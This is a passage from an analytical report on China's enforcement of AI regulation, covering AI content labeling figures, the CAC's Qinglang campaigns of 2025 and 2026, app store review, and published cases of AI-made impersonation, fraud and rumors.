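But size could easily have mattered too. Taking down a popular video editor would disrupt far more users and businesses than removing an obscure mini-program. Zhang's account of a regulator that is gentle with the industry's leaders would also fit both outcomes. Three cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A small company that had passed its assessment and broke only the labeling rules would be a better comparison with ByteDance.

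The ByteDance case shows that large companies are not exempt. The CAC publicly named three well-known products and reported penalties for individual staff, whereas it did not name either of the smaller companies in its September notice. For a company that depends on its reputation with officials, that publicity may have done more harm than a fine.

### What the totals count

A much larger figure has circulated in English. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Chinese authorities removed more than 98,000 accounts for posting AI content without proper labels. *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse*, from the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, describes the accounts as "sanctioned", which could mean something milder than removal. (*Zimeiti*, or "self-media", are independent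 online publishers.) It also reports that many of the accounts had hidden the AI origin of their videos, so presumably some were sanctioned for other reasons. No official notice with the figure has surfaced. Until one does, 98,000 is not a reliable count of accounts removed for missing labels, and comparing it with February's 13,421 would suggest an escalation that may not have happened.

The official totals can't be added together either. When the CAC announced the short-video rules in May, it reported that platforms had removed more than 520,000 illegal short videos and punished more than 68,000 accounts since January. That period includes the February action, so some videos and accounts may be counted twice. The May figures also cover misleading videos of every kind.

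On the first anniversary of the rules, Beijing's internet regulator announced that 68 major technology companies in the city had adopted visible and embedded labels, and that these labels now largely worked across platforms. The companies had labeled 597 billion items when they were generated and more than 800 million when they were distributed, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

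If the first number covers one year, it comes to about 1.6 billion items a day, which is plausible only if the count includes very small items, probably individual chatbot answers. Still, the count suggests that labeling at the source has become routine at these companies, which is an achievement for a rule one year old. Cross-platform recognition also matters, because a platform can mark a video as confirmed only if it can read the label that another company's generator wrote.

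Most people never publish what a chatbot tells them, so the nearly 750-fold gap between the two totals doesn't mean that almost all labels disappear between generation and posting. The figures also leave out AI content that never had a label, and judging the rules requires knowing how much of it there is. With 800 million items given a notice, Beijing's figures are compatible with coverage of 80 percent, if users posted one billion AI items on these platforms, or 10 percent, if they posted eight billion.

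*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses China, six other countries and the European Union, but it scores what each government's policies provide on paper and doesn't estimate how well enforcement works.

An outside tester could measure coverage directly by posting a few hundred AI videos, some without their metadata, and counting how many received a notice. To test detection properly, the tester would have to leave the videos undeclared, which would break Article 10 of the Labeling Measures.

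## The Qinglang campaigns against AI misuse

Filing and labeling are permanent duties, but the CAC does much of its searching for violators during Qinglang campaigns, which last a few months each. It runs several a year on different subjects. In February 2025, it made AI misuse a central focus of that year's campaigns (Guo and Fu, 2025, *China targets AI misuse in 2025 cyberspace cleanup initiative*). The first campaign devoted to AI began that April, and a second followed in April 2026.

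### How a campaign runs

The national CAC opens a campaign by sending the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees a notice that lists the targets and sets a time limit. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright* (2026), for example, started a two-month drive against malicious hype about companies. Because these notices instruct officials, companies' own duties still come from the Interim Measures and the other rules. The campaign determines which of those rules officials will concentrate on for the next few months.

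Provincial offices then search for violations and press platforms to do the same. During the 2026 AI campaign, Beijing's office combined the platforms' own checks with routine patrols, software screening and tips. According to the CAC's July account, carried by Xinhua, Jiangsu opened a channel for reporting five kinds of violation, and Guangdong sent officials on site and summoned companies. At the end of each phase, the CAC usually publishes totals and a few "typical cases".

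Scholars call this campaign-style enforcement. *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance* (Nicole Ning Liu and colleagues, 2015) defines it as an extraordinary mobilization of administrative resources, with political backing, to reach a specific target within a set period. The sociologist Zhou Xueguang has argued that Chinese leaders turn to campaigns because routine administration fails. The central government depends on local officials who have many other tasks and their own interests, and a campaign temporarily puts one task ahead of the rest.

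The usual criticism of campaigns is that their results fade when officials move on. In November 2014, for example, officials closed factories and restricted traffic around Beijing for an international summit. The sky cleared, but the smog soon returned. Campaigns also reward officials for large totals, which an office can reach faster by having posts deleted than by investigating a company. This is a reason for caution with all the figures below.

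### The 2025 campaign

The CAC launched the first AI campaign on 30 April 2025 and planned it to run for three months in two phases. The first phase dealt mainly with tools. Its targets included services that had skipped filing or registration, software that cloned faces or voices without consent, lessons in making deepfakes, and missing labels (China Daily, 2025). The second phase was to deal with what people made with the tools, including rumors, pornography, impersonation and content that harmed children.

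On 20 June the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 items of content and 3,700 accounts. English-language reports differ on what happened to the accounts. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, wrote that the CAC "handled" them, but CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English channel, reported that they were "shut down". The CAC's usual word, 处置, covers anything from restriction to removal, so "handled" is the safer translation.

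Shanghai published its own figures eight days earlier. TechNode (2025) reported that the city's office had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalized more than 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents. If the national totals include these, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the items and 77 percent of the products. A large share is to be expected because Xiaohongshu (RedNote), Bilibili and the shopping company PDD are based there, but this one is so large that some other provinces must have reported very little or counted differently.

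The Shanghai figures also help explain what counts as a "product." An agent here is often a character or assistant that a user sets up on someone else's platform, perhaps in a few minutes. If most of the 3,500 products were agents, far fewer than 3,500 companies lost a product.

No national totals for the second phase have surfaced. The CAC had promised that this phase would standardize penalties and set up longer-term supervision, but the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results of Clear and Bright* stops at the June results. The closest later figure is in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025), which reports that the CAC announced in November 2025 that platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation. That announcement concerned misleading marketing, and it is unclear how many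 of those accounts, if any, were punished as part of the campaign.

### The 2026 campaign

The second campaign began on 30 April 2026 and was to last four months. Its first phase again targeted unfiled models and weak labeling. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) also lists inadequate security review, unsafe training data and data poisoning (planting material that corrupts what a model learns).

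The second phase turned to false, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and fake accounts run with AI. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the campaign also covered "digital swill", the CAC's term for low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values.

| | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | 2026, phase two |
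|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Products handled | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts handled | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

Xinhua's September report in English attributes the figures in the last column to the campaign without mentioning phases. They must cover only the second phase, because the CAC had already counted more items and far more products by July.

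In the first phase, officials also took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets. The datasets were an unusual target because the Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public, while datasets are raw material that developers download. The CAC did not name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. They may have contained poisoned data or forbidden political content.

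The fall from 14,000 products to 2,400 probably reflects the change of targets. The CAC also described the larger group as websites, apps, agents and other AI products, but the smaller one as "websites, applications and others", with no mention of agents. If officials stopped counting agents, the total would fall sharply even if they did the same amount of work.

### Why the totals rose

From the first phase of the 2025 campaign to the first phase of the 2026 campaign, the number of products rose fourfold, items more than sixfold and accounts sevenfold. Some of the increase is due to a longer reporting period, since the 2025 results came 51 days after the launch and the 2026 results 67 days after. Per day, products rose about threefold, and items and accounts each rose about fivefold.

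Officials also had much more AI to inspect. In March 2025 the national list held 346 filed services, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it held 988. If the unfiled part of the market grew at the same rate, officials could have handled nearly three times as many products a day without becoming any stricter. The number of filed services is a crude measure of the market, though, and doesn't show much about how many videos people make.

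The definition of a violation also widened, so a product that would not have counted as a violation in 2025 could have counted as one in 2026. Data poisoning was a new target, and the Labeling Measures, which took effect between the campaigns, gave inspectors a detailed standard for checking products. The Next Web argues that the 2026 campaign had "more legal teeth" for this reason.

Enforcement may also have become stricter, since market growth alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in the daily number of accounts. But measuring strictness requires knowing what share of violators officials caught and what then happened to them, and the campaign totals include neither. The CAC publishes some penalty figures for its work as a whole. In 2025 its local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator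 details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about one fine for every eleven summonses, across all subjects from data leaks to banned content. Comparable figures for AI alone would be a better measure of severity than counts of deleted posts.

### Fourteen thousand products and 1,586 approved ones

At the end of June 2026, the national lists of filings and registrations contained 1,586 entries in total. The campaign had handled almost nine products for every entry, but the two figures measure different things, so the ratio does not show that nine in ten AI products in China were illegal.

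The CAC did not break down the 14,000 products by violation. Some may have had poor labels or weak filters, and these could include filed services. Many were presumably agents, which run on a platform's model and would not normally need separate filings. Shanghai's 2025 figures suggest that few of the cases involved filing. Alongside the 2,700 agents, TechNode reports penalties for only three services that had failed to meet the registration requirements. Even if officials in 2026 penalized filing failures at ten times that rate, those cases would explain only a small fraction of the 14,000.

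The word "handled" covers a range of outcomes here too. In its September notice, which Xinhua republished, the CAC described warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure for products that refused to correct their faults. Some operators that cooperated may therefore have only had to fix the product.

### App stores and other private inspectors

In the 2025 campaign, Zhejiang's internet regulator found a face-swapping app that had not gone through a security assessment and ordered app stores to remove it. In 2026 Huawei added a special review of filing and labeling to its own app store, so it now checks developers' apps before any official has looked at them.

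App store review partly answers the standard criticism that enforcement lapses when a campaign ends, since the store can keep checking after officials have moved on. It also takes almost none of the CAC's resources. But developers may lose access to customers, because Huawei has little to gain from admitting a small app whose status is unclear and could face trouble with the regulator if it guesses wrong. A rejected developer would also have no official decision to challenge. The CAC has not published how many apps the new review has turned away, and the review cannot catch services that run on an ordinary website, as the Jiangsu reseller's did.

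According to the CAC, Zhipu built a moderation model to recheck conversations in which the user's intent reverses partway through. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies as training data is collected and prepared. Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded their libraries of faces, voices and known violations. The CAC published no test of whether any of these measures worked.

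Large companies appear in both of the 2026 notices almost entirely as helpers. Zhejiang's office gave its main platforms individual compliance advice, under the slogan "one company, one policy", but did not name the apps it punished. The CAC is willing to embarrass a big company, since it publicly criticized ByteDance over labels two days before the campaign began. But within the campaign, regulators credited the firms they named and penalized small ones, much as Zhang's account would predict.

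### Fraud, impersonation and children

The CAC's September notice lists 23 of the 49,000 accounts handled as examples, with part of each name replaced by asterisks so that outsiders can't look them up. Officials chose these accounts to warn others, so they are a poor sample of the total, but they do show what kinds of content the CAC is willing to be seen acting against.

Several cases involve deceiving people for money. Some accounts used AI-generated presenters to advertise products falsely, and the CAC accused accounts in this group of misleading the elderly. Others promoted "hosting" software that runs social media accounts and posts comments as if a real person were doing it. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage* (2026), another machine-written summary, reports that police in Shenzhen detained a man over damage to the drink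 maker. He had used AI to make a video claiming that the company's founder did not drink his own product. The entry attributes a loss of more than 70 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in market value to the video, but share prices fall for many reasons, so the video may not account for all of it.

Impersonation appears more often than any other misuse. After the campaign, on 6 November 2026, the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and handled 3,961 accounts that used AI to imitate public figures. In its examples, which Xinhua reprinted, some accounts copied celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and some used photographs of the celebrities' relatives. Two spread rumors, including one that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Others spoke as the celebrity in the first person to attract followers. The CAC also said it had dealt with platforms where the problem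 was serious, but it did not name them or give the penalties. The number of accounts is well below the 11,000 of November 2025. Impersonation may have declined, or the two counts may cover different periods.

The cases on minors include AI videos of pregnant or fighting children and disturbing cartoons aimed at young viewers. They also include the only products in the September examples, four sites or apps hosting agents with pornographic pictures, profiles or conversations. Regulators in many countries would act against most of this material, and these cases support the view of the CAC as a consumer watchdog.

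### Rumors and the police

The police run a separate campaign called Jingwang ("clean net"). On 24 November 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of people who had used AI to invent or spread rumors. Police said the motive in eight of them was to attract attention and followers. The rumors described in Xinhua's copy of the notice include a video of a glass bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie, a flood at a Guangzhou night market, and a claim that an exam candidate lost more than 400 points because someone had swapped the papers. One fan forged a post in which a performer complained about a canceled show.

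Three of the ten cases led to criminal measures, a category that includes detention and bail before trial. They involved the bridge, the flood and a man who made pictures of himself in police uniform among police vehicles. The other seven led to administrative penalties. Under one of the two applicable laws quoted in the notice, deliberately spreading rumors that disturb public order normally brings five to ten days in detention and a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). Under the other, inventing a disaster, epidemic or similar emergency can bring up to three years in prison if it seriously disrupts order, and up to seven if the consequences are grave.

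Police have considerable discretion in choosing between the two. A false report that norovirus had closed schools in four provinces brought only an administrative penalty, although police said it had caused panic, as they did in the bridge and flood cases. All ten cases concern individuals, who can be detained over a single video, while the companies that skipped their security assessments faced a warning or the loss of a product.

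### Politically sensitive content

Most of the published cases have no obvious political content, but some protect the state's image. In June 2026 the CAC penalized several accounts for AI-made false information about the military and accused them of damaging the military's image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). The case of the fake policeman arguably protects the state's image too.

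The National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, ran its own one-month drive from January 2026 against unauthorized AI alterations of existing films and dramas. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026) reports that platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalized over 100 accounts, and that removals had reached nearly 29,000 by 31 March. The targets included alterations of classic television dramas, heroic figures, and historical and revolutionary themes, largely from the Party's own past. A comic version of a revolutionary hero can both offend the Party and infringe a studio's copyright, and the regulator did not separate the two. In its September cases, the CAC objected to vulgar plots and distorted characters in similar alterations of novels such as *Journey to the West*.

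None of the published AI cases involves someone who used AI to criticize a leader or a policy. The CAC may prefer not to publicize such material, and platforms may delete it under older rules without counting it as AI misuse. But the CAC does sometimes publicize action against unwelcome opinion. In 2025 it announced a campaign against "pessimistic" sentiment, in which platforms banned influencers with millions of followers and silenced users who recommended frugal living, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). The lack of similar cases in the CAC's AI notices is therefore weak evidence that political criticism was a small part of the AI campaigns.
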